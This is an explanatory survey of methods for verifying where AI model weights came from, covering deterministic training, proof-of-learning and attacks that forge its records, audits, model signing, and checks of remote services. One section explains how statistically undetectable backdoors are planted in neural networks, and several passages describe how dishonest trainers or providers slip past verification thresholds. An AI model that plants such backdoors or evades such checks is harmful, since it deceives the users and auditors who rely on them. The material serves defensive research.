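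At larger input sizes, CertiSum's training steps took 11.8 to 60.5 percent longer than those of the version without exact sums. It still ran at 1 to 1.24 times the speed of ordinary 16-bit training. Speed also depends on the data, and steps took 16 to 22 percent longer on computer code than on web text.

This has much less overhead than RepOps, but the test was also much smaller. Each step in the AMD–Nvidia comparison used one text of 4,096 tokens, for a total of about 819,000 tokens. Open-1B was trained on nearly 500,000 times as many.

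| Method | Reported by | Same bits across | Largest test | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic FlashAttention-3 | Qiang and colleagues | Repeats on the same machines | Attention's backward pass | Up to 37.9% lower throughput in that pass |
| DeepSeek's deterministic software | *DeepSeek-V4* | Repeats and positions in a batch | The DeepSeek-V4 models | "Minimal" |
| Rounding records | Srivastava and colleagues | Three types of Nvidia GPU | Fine-tuning with 117 million weights | 1.2–1.7 times the training time, plus the records |
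| RepOps | Donaghy and colleagues | Ordinary processors, Nvidia and Apple GPUs | 1.61 billion weights, 400 billion tokens | 5.2–6.8 times slower, before hashing |
| CertiSum | Rhyner and colleagues | AMD and Nvidia GPUs; different arrangements on AMD | 8 billion weights, 200 steps | 11.8–60.5% longer steps |

The costs in the table have different baselines. CertiSum's, for example, is relative to 4-bit training and RepOps's to 16-bit training.

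### When the recipe determines the weights

Let ρ stand for every rounding choice that a recipe leaves open. The final weights W are then a function of both:

W = F(recipe, ρ).

In a repeatable run, the recipe fixes every choice that affects the weights, so it fully determines them. Anyone who follows it will regenerate the same model and can confirm the match by comparing hashes.

A complete recipe has to specify the order in which numbers are added, but this order isn't fully public for closed libraries such as cuBLAS. Yang and colleagues worked it out by experiment for cuBLAS's matrix multiplication. They wrote their own programs, which matched cuBLAS's results bit for bit on three recent types of Nvidia GPU, except in cases affected by a bug they found in cuBLAS. So a missing order can sometimes be recovered after the training run.

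A complete training recipe, including the data, can take up more space than the model's weights. Open-1B's weights take up about 3.2 gigabytes, while its 400 billion training tokens, at 17 bits each, take up about 850 gigabytes. Storing the weights is therefore a better way to make sure the model can be restored. The recipe is smaller than the weights only if the data remain available elsewhere, because it can then refer to the data files by their hashes instead of including them.

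If the run isn't repeatable, the recipe lacks ρ. In the ResNet-50 example, the corrections needed for one other type of GPU would total only about 7 megabytes over 100 passes, compared with 92 megabytes for the weights. But if nobody recorded them during the run, there is no known way to work them out from the recipe, and rerunning the recipe produces another instance.

Repeatability also helps anyone trying to guess a secret model's seed, especially if the developer chose a popular number such as 42, the seed used for Open-1B.

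### Exact rebuilds or equivalent systems?

Software developers call a program's build reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program. Projects such as Debian, a free operating system, use reproducible builds to detect whether someone has tampered with the computer that produced the official copy.

Hatta (2026) argues in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that the training of open AI models should be exactly repeatable. Copyleft licenses require anyone who distributes a program to share its source code, which is useful because the source determines what the program does. A model's published code and data determine its weights only if training is repeatable. Hatta therefore wants developers to list every input, including the exact training data, make training deterministic, and either specify the hardware or supply software that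 removes its influence. Hatta also wants independent organizations to repeat the training and publish hashes of the results.

Hatta accepts that retraining a model with a trillion weights would be far too expensive for most organizations. He suggests starting with small, specialized models and letting outsiders rebuild only parts of a training run, much as Open-1B's auditors can.

To meet the Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative published in October 2024, developers must release their code and weights, along with enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system, not necessarily an identical one. They don't have to release the data itself because they often can't legally share it, for example if it contains personal information or copyrighted text.

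Critics such as the Software Freedom Conservancy object that an equivalent dataset is not the original, so the definition doesn't make the development process reproducible. Hatta adds that even releasing everything would not be enough. The top level of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework requires raw data, checkpoints and logs, but retraining with all of them still doesn't guarantee the same weights.

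The weaker standard is enough for someone who wants to study a model, adapt it or train a similar one. It can't show that the published weights came from the stated data, because even a rebuild from that data would have different weights. Hatta lets developers of very large models specify a numerical tolerance instead of exact equality. For a complete run, that tolerance might have to be wide enough to accept a different instance. A tolerance is more useful for a single step from a shared checkpoint, where rounding has had little time to make the weights diverge.

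A standard that requires both exact repetition and public data would exclude many models, even if their developers can repeat the training run exactly. A developer who can't publish the data could still let an auditor repeat the run in private. That would show where the weights came from, but it would not give the public the data that the critics want.

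## How can someone show that a model came from a given training run?

A hash identifies a weight file but doesn't show whether its developer trained it as described, trained it on other data or stole it. Someone could check by repeating the whole run, but only if the run repeats exactly, and this would take about as much computation as the original training. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence that a developer can collect during training and that others can check with much less computation.

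A court could use such evidence when two companies claim the same model. A customer who pays a provider to fine-tune a model could use it to find out whether the provider did the work.

### A record of the run

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that developers keep a record of training. The record contains the weights after every k steps, a list of the examples in each batch, hashes of those examples, and the settings. The developer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp. This prevents a thief from copying the record and claiming to have had it first.

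The verifier checks the record as follows:

1. Test whether the starting weights look like random draws from the distribution the developer named. If training started from an existing model, ask for that model's record too.
2. For each pass through the data, find the largest changes between consecutive checkpoints.
3. Replay those intervals. Load the recorded weights W_t, train on the recorded batches for k steps, and call the result W′.
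4. Accept the record if, for every replayed interval, the distance between W′ and the recorded checkpoint W_(t+k) is at most a threshold δ.

Without the first check, a thief could fine-tune a stolen model for a few steps, record those steps accurately and claim that the stolen weights were a random starting point. In the experiments, a model failed the check once at least one layer no longer looked random, which took an average of seven training steps for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and one step for the larger ResNet-50.

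A verifier can save work by replaying only the largest changes. Jia and colleagues expected errors in a false record to be easiest to detect there, because real training steps tend to be small. If a pass through the data has 390 steps and the verifier replays one interval of 39, the replay takes a tenth of the computation used for that pass.

The verifier may still end up seeing most of the data. With Q replayed intervals per pass, S steps per pass and E passes, the expected share of the data that the verifier sees at least once is

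1 − (1 − Q · k / S)^E.

In this example, the verifier would have seen 10 percent of the data after one pass and 65 percent after ten. The networks in the experiments were trained for 200 passes, after which the verifier would have seen practically all of it.

### Why faking a record was supposed to be expensive

Someone who steals a finished model has the last checkpoint in the record but none of the earlier ones. To work backwards, the thief would have to find the weights W_(t−1) for which

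W_t = W_(t−1) − η · ∇L(W_(t−1)).

Computing a training step backward is harder than computing it forward because the unknown earlier weights appear on both sides of the equation. In the one-weight network with valleys at 1 and −1, a training step from θ = 0.5 leads to 1.1 · 0.5 − 0.1 · 0.5³ = 0.5375. Going back from 0.5375 means solving the cubic equation 1.1θ − 0.1θ³ = 0.5375. In a large network, even checking one guess for W_(t−1) requires computing a gradient, which is most of the computation in a training step. Jia and colleagues concluded that faking a training record takes at least as much computation as training.

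Their argument covers someone who reverses each step exactly, but the verifier can't require exactness because rounding makes even an honest replay differ from the record. They measured these differences for ResNet-20 on the CIFAR-10 photographs, as a percentage of the distance between two independently trained networks. Replaying a single step gave an error of about 0.1 percent. Replaying all 78,000 steps gave 95.5 percent, even with the same starting weights and batches, so the replay ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated network. PyTorch's deterministic settings lowered this to 56.9 percent for ResNet-20 but did not help with ResNet-50.

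The threshold δ therefore has to be larger than any honest error and smaller than the distance between independent networks. Such a threshold exists only if the replayed intervals are short enough. Saving a checkpoint once per pass through the data, or every 390 steps, kept honest errors well below that distance. Many developers already save checkpoints that often.

### The dispute over false records

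The tolerance made it possible to fake a record with less computation than training takes, which refutes the general claim that faking one takes at least as much. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud cite several published attacks in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, and a 2023 paper is titled *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. Reversing every step exactly may still take as much computation as training, but a false record only has to pass the verifier's checks.

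A developer who did train the model may also lie about the data, for example to hide copyrighted books. Earlier papers reported that a training record could name the wrong data and still pass, because the verifier would mistake the remaining error for rounding error. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* by measuring both kinds of error in four networks with 1,601 to 5.7 million weights.

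In ordinary 32-bit training, replaying one honestly recorded step gave weights that differed from the recorded ones by at most about 10⁻⁶. When the record misstated a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest error from an honest record. The gap was narrower for bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits, but errors from false records were still about 100 times larger. Misstating a single example in a batch of 100 was harder to detect, and in bfloat16 the error was sometimes no larger than rounding would produce. But the error varied a lot during training, and a developer who wants to hide an example has to misstate every step that used it.

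These results depend on the verifier knowing how much error to expect from an honest replay. For a small digit classifier, Suliman and colleagues found errors of about 10⁻⁸ when the same type of GPU did the training and the replay, and about 10⁻⁷ between two types. Deterministic settings removed the error on the same type of GPU but raised it to about 10⁻⁶ between types. A verifier who measured 10⁻⁸ on their own machine and used that as the threshold would reject an honest developer who trained on a different type of GPU.

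Both sides of the dispute can be right, because they tested different things. The attacks showed that passing a loose check doesn't prove that a developer did the training. Suliman and colleagues showed that a verifier with a carefully measured threshold can catch the known ways of misstating whole batches, at least in small networks. They did not test records forged without training, so their results don't support the original claim about how much computation forgery takes. They also compared single steps, which requires a checkpoint after every step. For the billion-weight model, 143,000 such checkpoints would take 286 terabytes.

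In August 2025, Chang, Jiang and colleagues wrote in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* that the weakness of replay-based schemes had still not been fixed. They propose a check that needs no training data. The verifier constructs artificial data that reproduce part of the recorded training, then tests whether those data are realistic.

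### Testing whether a model memorized its data

Choi and colleagues look for traces that the data leave in the checkpoints. A model usually does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they measure this by

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on d).

Suppose a developer claims to have trained on a batch of articles between two checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the model's loss is 3.40 on both the articles and held-out text, so M is 0. At the second, the loss is 3.20 on the articles and 3.30 on held-out text, so M is 0.10. If M had stayed at 0, the verifier would suspect that the developer never used the articles.

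The experiment used GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, memorization of each portion of the data was highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, then faded. The verifier can therefore check when data was used as well as whether it was used. The effect also appeared in published checkpoints of the Pythia models and was clearer at one billion weights than at 70 million. It was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

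The test can also limit how much of the claimed data a developer secretly skipped. The verifier looks at how much M changed for each held-out example and finds the value below which the lowest tenth lie. If the developer skipped a share κ of the claimed examples, those should behave like held-out text, so about a tenth of them should fall below this value. Some of the others may fall below it too. This gives

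κ ≤ (share of claimed examples below the value) / 0.1.

If 2 percent of the claimed examples are below the value, the developer skipped at most about 20 percent. In the experiments, this bound was close to the true percentage for honestly trained intervals, and the test consistently distinguished them from intervals where the developer skipped as little as 5 percent of the data.

These tests need losses on only 1 percent of the data. Choi and colleagues estimate that they take 1.3 percent of the compute used for the original training, assuming that running the model on an example takes a third as much compute as training on it. The verifier can then reserve replays, which take much more compute, for intervals that look suspicious.

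A developer might still choose the data or the starting weights to suit a model that already exists. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues derive the seed from the data. If d₁ to d_a are the training examples and r is a 32-bit number that the developer may choose, the seed is

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(d_a) ‖ r),

where H is a cryptographic hash function. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter in one example gives a completely different order, and the memorization test would show that the checkpoints don't match it. The developer therefore has to settle on the data before knowing what order they will come in. This doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the data don't exist in advance.

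Choi and colleagues say that their defenses defeat all the attacks on proof-of-learning published by then, but they don't claim that the defenses are provably secure. The largest gap is data that the developer used but did not declare, because the verifier can't test for memorization of unknown text. The verifier can detect a large addition because it moves the weights further than expected. In one experiment, this happened when the developer secretly added 50 percent more text of the same kind, or 5 percent more of a different kind (computer code). The verifier would miss a small addition in a few intervals.

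### Narrowing a disagreement to one operation

If training repeats bit for bit, the check doesn't need to tolerate small numerical differences. Gensyn's *Verde* uses this exact repeatability to settle disputes between someone who trained a model and someone who checked the work. The two sides find the first training step on which they disagree, then the first operation in that step on which they disagree, such as one matrix multiplication. A referee, which can be a group of people or a program on a blockchain, recomputes only that operation and rules for whoever got it right.

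Two sides can compare hashes to quickly find a step where their runs diverge. Suppose they agree on the starting weights of a run with 143,000 steps but have different final weights. They compare hashes of their checkpoints halfway through. If the hashes match, a divergence must begin in the second half. Otherwise, one must begin in the first half. Halving the remaining range each time narrows it to a single step in at most 18 comparisons. This would not work with ordinary GPU rounding, because runs by two honest parties would differ almost immediately.

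Gensyn says that the protocol guarantees the correct result if at least one verifier is honest. That verifier still has to repeat enough of the training to notice the error, so only the referee is spared heavy computation. The protocol also depends on RepOps, the bit-exact but slow library used for Open-1B.

### Comparing gradients instead of weights

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) return to ordinary GPU arithmetic and try to set a better tolerance for the differences between GPUs. Their method is for customers who pay a provider to train an existing model further. Before the work starts, the customer or someone they appoint runs the same training procedure on several types of GPU and measures how much the gradients differ. A verifier later replays part of the provider's run and rejects it if the replayed gradients differ from the provider's by more than the gradients in those earlier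 runs differed from one another.

The comparison uses gradients because later operations can hide a deviation before it reaches the weights. Many training recipes, for example, shrink any gradient that is too large. The method also looks at how the differences are distributed across the gradient instead of combining them into one distance. Suppose a gradient has 1,000 entries and rounding changes each by one unit. If a dishonest provider changes ten of them by five units instead, the distance rises by only 11 percent, from 31.6 to 35.2. But the largest 1 percent of the differences are five times as large, so a check on that part of the distribution catches the change.

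The provider saves evidence once every s steps and commits to it on a blockchain before learning which intervals a committee will check. If a check fails, the provider loses a deposit. On a Qwen3 language model, increasing s from 1 to 2,000 reduced the evidence by a factor of about 2,000. The scheme added 14.3 percent to the computation, not counting the initial measurements.

Su and colleagues tested four common ways of cheating, including skipping data and using lower precision, and a fifth in which the provider knew the tolerance and tried to manipulate the model without exceeding it. None succeeded against their method. The fifth evaded both proof-of-learning and the memorization tests in at least one setting each, which is a further reason to doubt that the memorization tests are enough on their own.

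The method also rejects some honest work. The false rejection rate stayed below 0.5 percent when the training setup was the same as in the initial measurements. With a different setup, such as another dataset or verifier GPU, it averaged 0.055 percent but reached 1.1 percent in the worst case. If an honest interval has a 1.1 percent chance of failing, an audit of ten intervals rejects an honest provider about 10 percent of the time. A provider who could lose a deposit would probably want the tolerance measured on the setup used for the training run.

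A deviation passes the check if it changes the gradients by no more than the tolerance. Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimizer's running averages from their security argument, and they assume that most of the committee is honest.

### Random checks of sealed records

How often random checks catch a false record depends mainly on how much of it is false. If k of N steps are false and the verifier checks s steps at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is

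1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 200 steps and ten checks, this is 5 percent for one false step, 23 percent for five and 41 percent for ten. If half the steps are false, it is more than 99.9 percent. Random checks are therefore good at catching a provider who skips much of the work to save money, but poor at catching one who makes a single harmful change. For a 90 percent chance of checking that one step, the verifier would have to check 180 of the 200.

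The calculation assumes that the developer can't change the record after learning which steps the verifier will check. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) therefore has the provider seal the record first. Each step's entry contains a hash that depends on the previous entry, so changing one entry would change every later hash. The verifier draws the random steps only after the record is sealed. To check a step, the verifier loads the last checkpoint before it and replays every step in between. The checkpoint has to include the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random number generators and the position in the data, because a replay from the weights alone would give a different result.

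This method requires the replay to match bit for bit, so the replay has to use the same type of GPU and the same software. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned LoRA adapters for models with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights and replayed 2,100 steps, all of which matched exactly. At 7 billion weights, the method increased training time by 13.4 to 49.9 percent, with the larger figure for longer texts. Deterministic GPU operations caused nearly all of this increase, while the hashes and checkpoints added less than 1 percent.

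In a complete trial, researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model for 100 steps and planted three deviations: two false reports and one skipped update. The verifier drew ten steps at random and rejected the record on the eighth. The provider had reported no change in the weights for that step, but the replay gave a change of 0.085. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training, so checking even part of a short run can take a large share of the original training time.

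Xia and colleagues also tried spending most of the checks on steps with unusual losses or weight changes. When the provider had secretly quadrupled the learning rate in five of 200 steps, 19 checks gave the same 90 percent chance of success as 74 random ones. When the provider had skipped five updates, the method needed 33 checks in one run but 92 in two others, because most of the skipped steps didn't look unusual. A verifier wouldn't know in advance which case applies.

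### Checking the run while it happens

In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), a program on the trainer's own machines checks the run during training. For every step, the program records a short summary of the weights before and after, a hash of the optimizer's state and a hash of the data. The weights after one step have to match those before the next, so the trainer can't change them between steps. The program also repeats about 1 percent of the steps, chosen at random. If it picks each step independently, it has a 37 percent chance of missing all of 100 false steps and less than a 1 percent chance of missing all of 500.

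Hashing all the weights at every step would be slow, so the program first multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix with fewer columns and hashes only the result. In the simplest case, it might replace a row of weights with their sum. A trainer could then raise one weight by 0.1 and lower another by 0.1 without changing the sum. If the program instead uses l suitable combinations of the weights, a trainer has to alter at least l + 1 weights in a row to keep the result exactly the same. Liu and Sharma expect the random repeats to catch changes to that many weights.

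The experiments used models with between 100 million and 2.02 billion weights. For the largest, which was trained on two GPUs, the method increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent. These increases were measured over 100 million tokens, a small fraction of a normal training run. In tests where data was added, removed or replaced, the method detected nearly every change that was large enough, according to earlier research, to corrupt a model. It detected added data much more reliably than the memorization tests did.

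Anyone can check the resulting certificate without repeating the training or learning how it worked. Someone who has a particular text can also use the certificate to check that the trainer used it, or that the trainer did not.

All of this depends on the checking program, which runs on machines the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma scramble its code so that it is hard to understand, and assume the trainer can't alter or imitate it. That is a strong assumption when a determined cheater has full control of the computer. In their mathematical proof, they instead assume a cryptographic method of showing that the program ran correctly, which would be safer but slower. The certificate is better suited to comparing research results, its main purpose so far, than to disputes in which a company has a lot to gain from faking a certificate.

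### Proofs that keep the data secret

Most of these checks require someone to see training data or checkpoints, which a developer may be unwilling or legally unable to share. A zero-knowledge proof of training lets the developer keep them private. The developer publishes commitments to the data, the starting weights and the final weights, then proves that the committed values satisfy the equations of every training step. *HuRef* uses zero-knowledge proofs to show how its pictures were made, but proving a training run takes far more computation.

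A single training step requires many equations, because computing the gradient takes many multiplications and additions. Xia and colleagues built a checker (not itself zero-knowledge) that treats a training step as a list of such equations. For a test model with only two layers, each 64 neurons wide, the list had 424,014 equations. The proof covers only what the equations include, so if they leave out the optimizer's running averages, for example, the developer could change those undetected.

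Liu and Sharma cite a time of less than a second per training step for zkDL, a system published in 2025, on a model with 10 million weights. They consider such methods too slow for practical use. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a billion-weight model would need up to 100 seconds per step, so 143,000 steps could take about five and a half months. Larger batches would probably add to this. *Zero Knowledge Verification for Frontier AI Training Is Possible*, a 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, is more optimistic.

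Some systems reduce the computation needed by proving only part of the training. VeriML has the developer commit to every step but prove only a random selection, so it may miss a false step, as other random checks can. Others, such as VeriLoRA, prove only the fine-tuning of small adapters.

| Method | Largest model tested | Reported cost | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning (Jia and colleagues) | ResNet-50, about 23 million weights | About one checkpoint per pass, plus the replays | Checkpoints and data |
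| Memorization tests (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion weights | 1.3% of the training cost, plus any replays | Checkpoints and data |
| OVIG (Su and colleagues) | A Qwen3 model | 14.3% more computation | Checkpoints and data for checked intervals |
| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | 2.02 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | A certificate |
| ReplayAudit (Xia and colleagues) | 14 billion weights, adapters only | 13.4–49.9% more training time at 7 billion weights, plus the replays | Checkpoints and data for checked intervals |
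| zkDL (cited by Liu and Sharma) | 10 million weights | Up to a second per step | Commitments and a proof |

The sizes in the table are not fully comparable. In ReplayAudit, most of the 14 billion weights stayed fixed and only a small adapter changed, whereas Liu and Sharma trained all 2.02 billion.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The processor hashes the program and uses a manufacturer-certified key to sign a statement that this program ran and produced a certain result. If the program trains a model, the statement can include hashes of the data, the settings and the final weights. A verifier then only has to check the signature, without seeing the data or repeating any training steps.

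Su and colleagues like the efficiency of this approach but call it an incomplete basis for trust. The verifier must trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key or broken into the protected area. Attackers may also learn secrets indirectly, for instance by observing how a program uses memory, and recent studies have found such risks for AI programs on secure hardware. According to Xia and colleagues, a system called AFTUNE therefore combines protected hardware with replays of randomly chosen steps.

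The verifier also has to inspect the program behind the signed hash. If the program loads data that it omits from the statement, the signature will still be valid, but the account of the training will be wrong.

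## What does a matching fingerprint justify trusting?

A matching fingerprint lets people apply what they know about one model to another copy of it. If an auditor has tested a model and a downloaded file has the same hash, the auditor's findings apply to the download too. But the match doesn't show that those findings are correct. Its other limits depend on whether someone is downloading weights, using a remote service, relying on an audit or holding a company to a promise to keep a retired model.

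### What a signature adds to a hash

Comparing hashes helps only if the expected hash comes from somewhere an attacker can't change. If a download page lists the hash beside the file, someone who breaks into the site can replace both. A digital signature protects against this. The publisher creates two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Only the secret key can produce signatures that pass a check with the public key, so an intruder who replaces the file can't sign the replacement in the publisher's name.

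Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to sign models, developed at the Open Source Security Foundation. A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. The publisher hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The user then checks the download in three steps:

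1. Check the manifest's signature against the publisher's public key.
2. Hash the downloaded files.
3. Reject the model if any hash differs from the one in the manifest.

If each file has its own signature, an attacker could combine genuine weights with the genuine tokenizer from another version. Both files would pass verification, but the model would process its input incorrectly.

Anyone can sign a model with their own key, so the user also has to check who signed it. For example, IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* tells users to confirm that the signature on a Granite model belongs to a particular IBM email address.

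Some large publishers already sign their models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs all its Granite 4.0 checkpoints on Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, a similar site owned by Google, signed models automatically on upload. But Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models, and many of its repositories offer little cryptographic assurance of where a model came from, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026).

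A signature also protects only those who check it. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, notes that operators still have to set up this check by hand when their servers download models. Speed is not a good reason to skip it, because hashing a model during the download added less than 0.1 percent to the delivery time in Kliukovkin's measurements, although hashing it afterwards added as much as 53 percent.

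*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, treats every signature as a claim by the signer. The claim can be that a model has a certain hash, came from a certain process or reached a certain test score. The signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the claim is true. The paper says that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. If a claim turns out to be false, users can stop trusting the signer.

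CoSAI also says that signing completely eliminates the risk that a distributor alters a model. That is too strong, because many people run files quantized by someone other than the original developer. Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest quantizer can validly sign a tampered file. The signature shows who made the file, but not that it is a faithful version of the original weights.

Comparing a quantized file with an honest rebuild works well only if the two should match exactly. When Liu and Tsai allowed for rounding differences between computers, someone could change up to about 0.2 percent of the weights, or two million in the billion-weight model, by one step each undetected.

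For files without a signature, a similarity fingerprint may be the only evidence of origin. Cisco released a free tool for comparing models this way in April 2026. According to Help Net Security, the tool classifies two models as related if their architectures are identical, and compares their weights only if the architecture check is inconclusive. By that rule, the ten PolyPythias models of each size would all count as related, although each was trained separately.

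### A genuine file can hide a backdoor

A developer can sign a model that contains a deliberate flaw. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that, for some networks, even an examiner with all the weights and unlimited computing power can barely do better than guessing whether the flaw is there.

The flaw is a secret change to the input that hardly affects the output. Suppose a network's first layer has one neuron with weights 0.62, −1.04 and 0.43. The input (5, 2, 7) gives 4.03 and the input (6, 3, 8) gives 4.04, because adding 1 to all three numbers changes the sum by only 0.01. The later layers receive almost the same value, so the network's output is almost the same. Anyone who knows the secret change z = (1, 1, 1) can apply it to any input. Someone with a real backdoor of this kind might visibly alter a picture that an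 image-matching system would still match to the original.

Anyone could find z by trial and error if there were only three weights. But finding whole numbers that nearly cancel out for every neuron at once is believed to be infeasible when there are thousands of inputs and many neurons. It is hard for the same kind of reason that some newer encryption methods are hard to break: both rely on problems about grids of points called lattices. The trainer can avoid this problem by choosing z first and then drawing random weights that fit it.

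The proof makes three assumptions about the network:

- The first layer turns n inputs into a smaller number m of values, using random weights from a bell curve that training never changes.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink the differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Under these assumptions, the statistical distance between honest and backdoored models is about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 10,000 inputs and 100 neurons, this is 0.1. If half the models were backdoored, no examiner would then be right more than 55 percent of the time.

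Bogdanov and colleagues measure the strength of the backdoor by comparing two distances: how close the closest pair of outputs is that anyone else can efficiently find, and how close the trainer can get using z. The ratio is at least about

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β),

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch differences. In the example, this is about 10^27 / β.

The result doesn't cover ordinary language models, which train their first layer along with the rest. The experiments were also small. In one, a backdoored picture of an ankle boot gave an output much closer to the original's than another boot picture did.

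For the networks it does cover, neither a matching hash nor an inspection of the weights rules out a backdoor. Evidence about the training run could help, but only if it shows how the trainer generated the first layer's random numbers, since the rest of the training is the same with or without a backdoor. If the trainer had to derive those numbers from a seed they couldn't choose, they presumably couldn't fit the numbers to z.

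The backdoor can also serve as proof of who trained a model. The trainer reveals z, and a verifier, who needs only the model's outputs, runs the model on z and on an all-zeros input. If the two outputs are close enough, the verifier accepts, because nobody else could have found such a z, even with all the weights. Once z is public, anyone can repeat the demonstration, so Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs to keep z secret.

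This proves only who generated the first layer. Someone could keep that layer and train new ones behind it, and z would still work. The proof also applies only to the model as released, so a thief could probably destroy the evidence by altering the first layer slightly. In the small example, raising the last weight from 0.43 to 0.48 increases the effect of z from 0.01 to 0.06.

### Why a service's answers vary

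The user of a remote service can't hash the weights, and comparing answers is difficult because a model may answer the same prompt in different ways. Services usually pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Setting the temperature to 0 makes the service always pick the most likely token, but even then the answers can vary.

The variation comes from rounding. A service processes several users' requests in one batch, and, as in training, the batch size can affect the last digits of the scores. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one scores higher. The rest of the answer depends on that token, so the two versions can end up very different.

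LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports tests of this effect on Qwen3-8B. In one test, 50 trials with batches of varying content produced 18 different outputs for prompts of the same length. When the operations added numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, every trial gave the same output. This deterministic mode took about 34 percent longer on average.

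The type of GPU also affects a model's output. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 12 hardware and batch configurations in which a model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by up to 9 percent and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. The paper's method fixes the order of addition in the layers that do most of the arithmetic, and the outputs of those layers matched bit for bit on three types of Nvidia GPU. Attention and some smaller operations still use ordinary software, so whole answers might differ.

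### Testing a service from outside

If identical models can give different answers, an examiner can instead compare how often each answer appears. Suppose the advertised model answers "yes" to a question 60 percent of the time and a cheaper substitute does so 50 percent of the time. With 100 answers from each, the measured difference has a standard error of

√(0.6 · 0.4 / 100 + 0.5 · 0.5 / 100) = 0.07,

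or 7 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points is weak evidence. With 1,000 answers from each, the standard error is 2.2 points and the same gap is convincing.

The examiner also has to decide how many false alarms to accept. A test with a false alarm rate of 1 percent, run every day, would wrongly flag an honest service three or four times a year. If the reference answers all came from one type of GPU, a harmless change of hardware could cause more false alarms.

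Telling different models apart is easier than detecting a small change in one model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) cites LLMmap, a method that distinguishes 42 versions of language models with over 95 percent accuracy using eight questions. It also cites a study that found such tests unreliable when a provider makes a subtle substitution.

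Yao and Juarez, in *AuthPrint*, developed a check for image generators that assumes the provider may cheat after passing an audit. It works as follows:

1. During the audit, a trusted verifier collects many images from the model and secretly chooses a few pixel positions.
2. The verifier trains a second network to predict the values of those pixels from the whole image.
3. Later, a user submits an image. The verifier computes the average squared difference between the predicted and actual pixel values, and accepts the image if this is below a threshold.

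The second network has learned how pixels depend on each other in the audited model's images. These dependencies are slightly different in another generator's images, so the network's predictions are worse.

Yao and Juarez set the threshold to accept 95 percent of genuine images. With 16 or 32 secret pixels, the check accepted almost no images from generators that had the same architecture (StyleGAN2) but different training. It was less reliable for Stable Diffusion, a more modern type of generator, in tests that all used the same prompt.

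The threshold also makes the check reject one genuine image in 20. A user who submits ten genuine images has a 40 percent chance of at least one rejection, so a fair accusation would have to be based on the share of rejections among many images. The check also works only if the pixel positions and the second network stay secret and the provider uses the real model during the audit.

The ellipse and token-ranking signatures of language models distinguish similar models much more sharply, but they need probabilities or long rankings that few services provide.

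### Agreement beyond the tested inputs

Glukhov (2026) argues in the ICML paper *Position* that no finite number of matching answers can prove that two models compute the same function, though one different answer can disprove it.

For example, we could add a third neuron to the toy network:

y = 3 · ReLU(2x) + 5 · ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1,000).

The new neuron outputs zero for every x up to 1,000. A million tests in that range would find no difference from the original, but at x = 1,001 the output is higher by 1. A dishonest developer could likewise hide harmful behavior behind an input that testers are unlikely to try.

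Random tests can still show that two models rarely disagree. If the models give matching answers on N random inputs, we can be 95 percent confident that they disagree on less than about 3/N of such inputs, or 0.1 percent for 3,000 tests. This limit applies only to inputs drawn from the same source as the tests, so it doesn't cover inputs that an attacker chooses deliberately.

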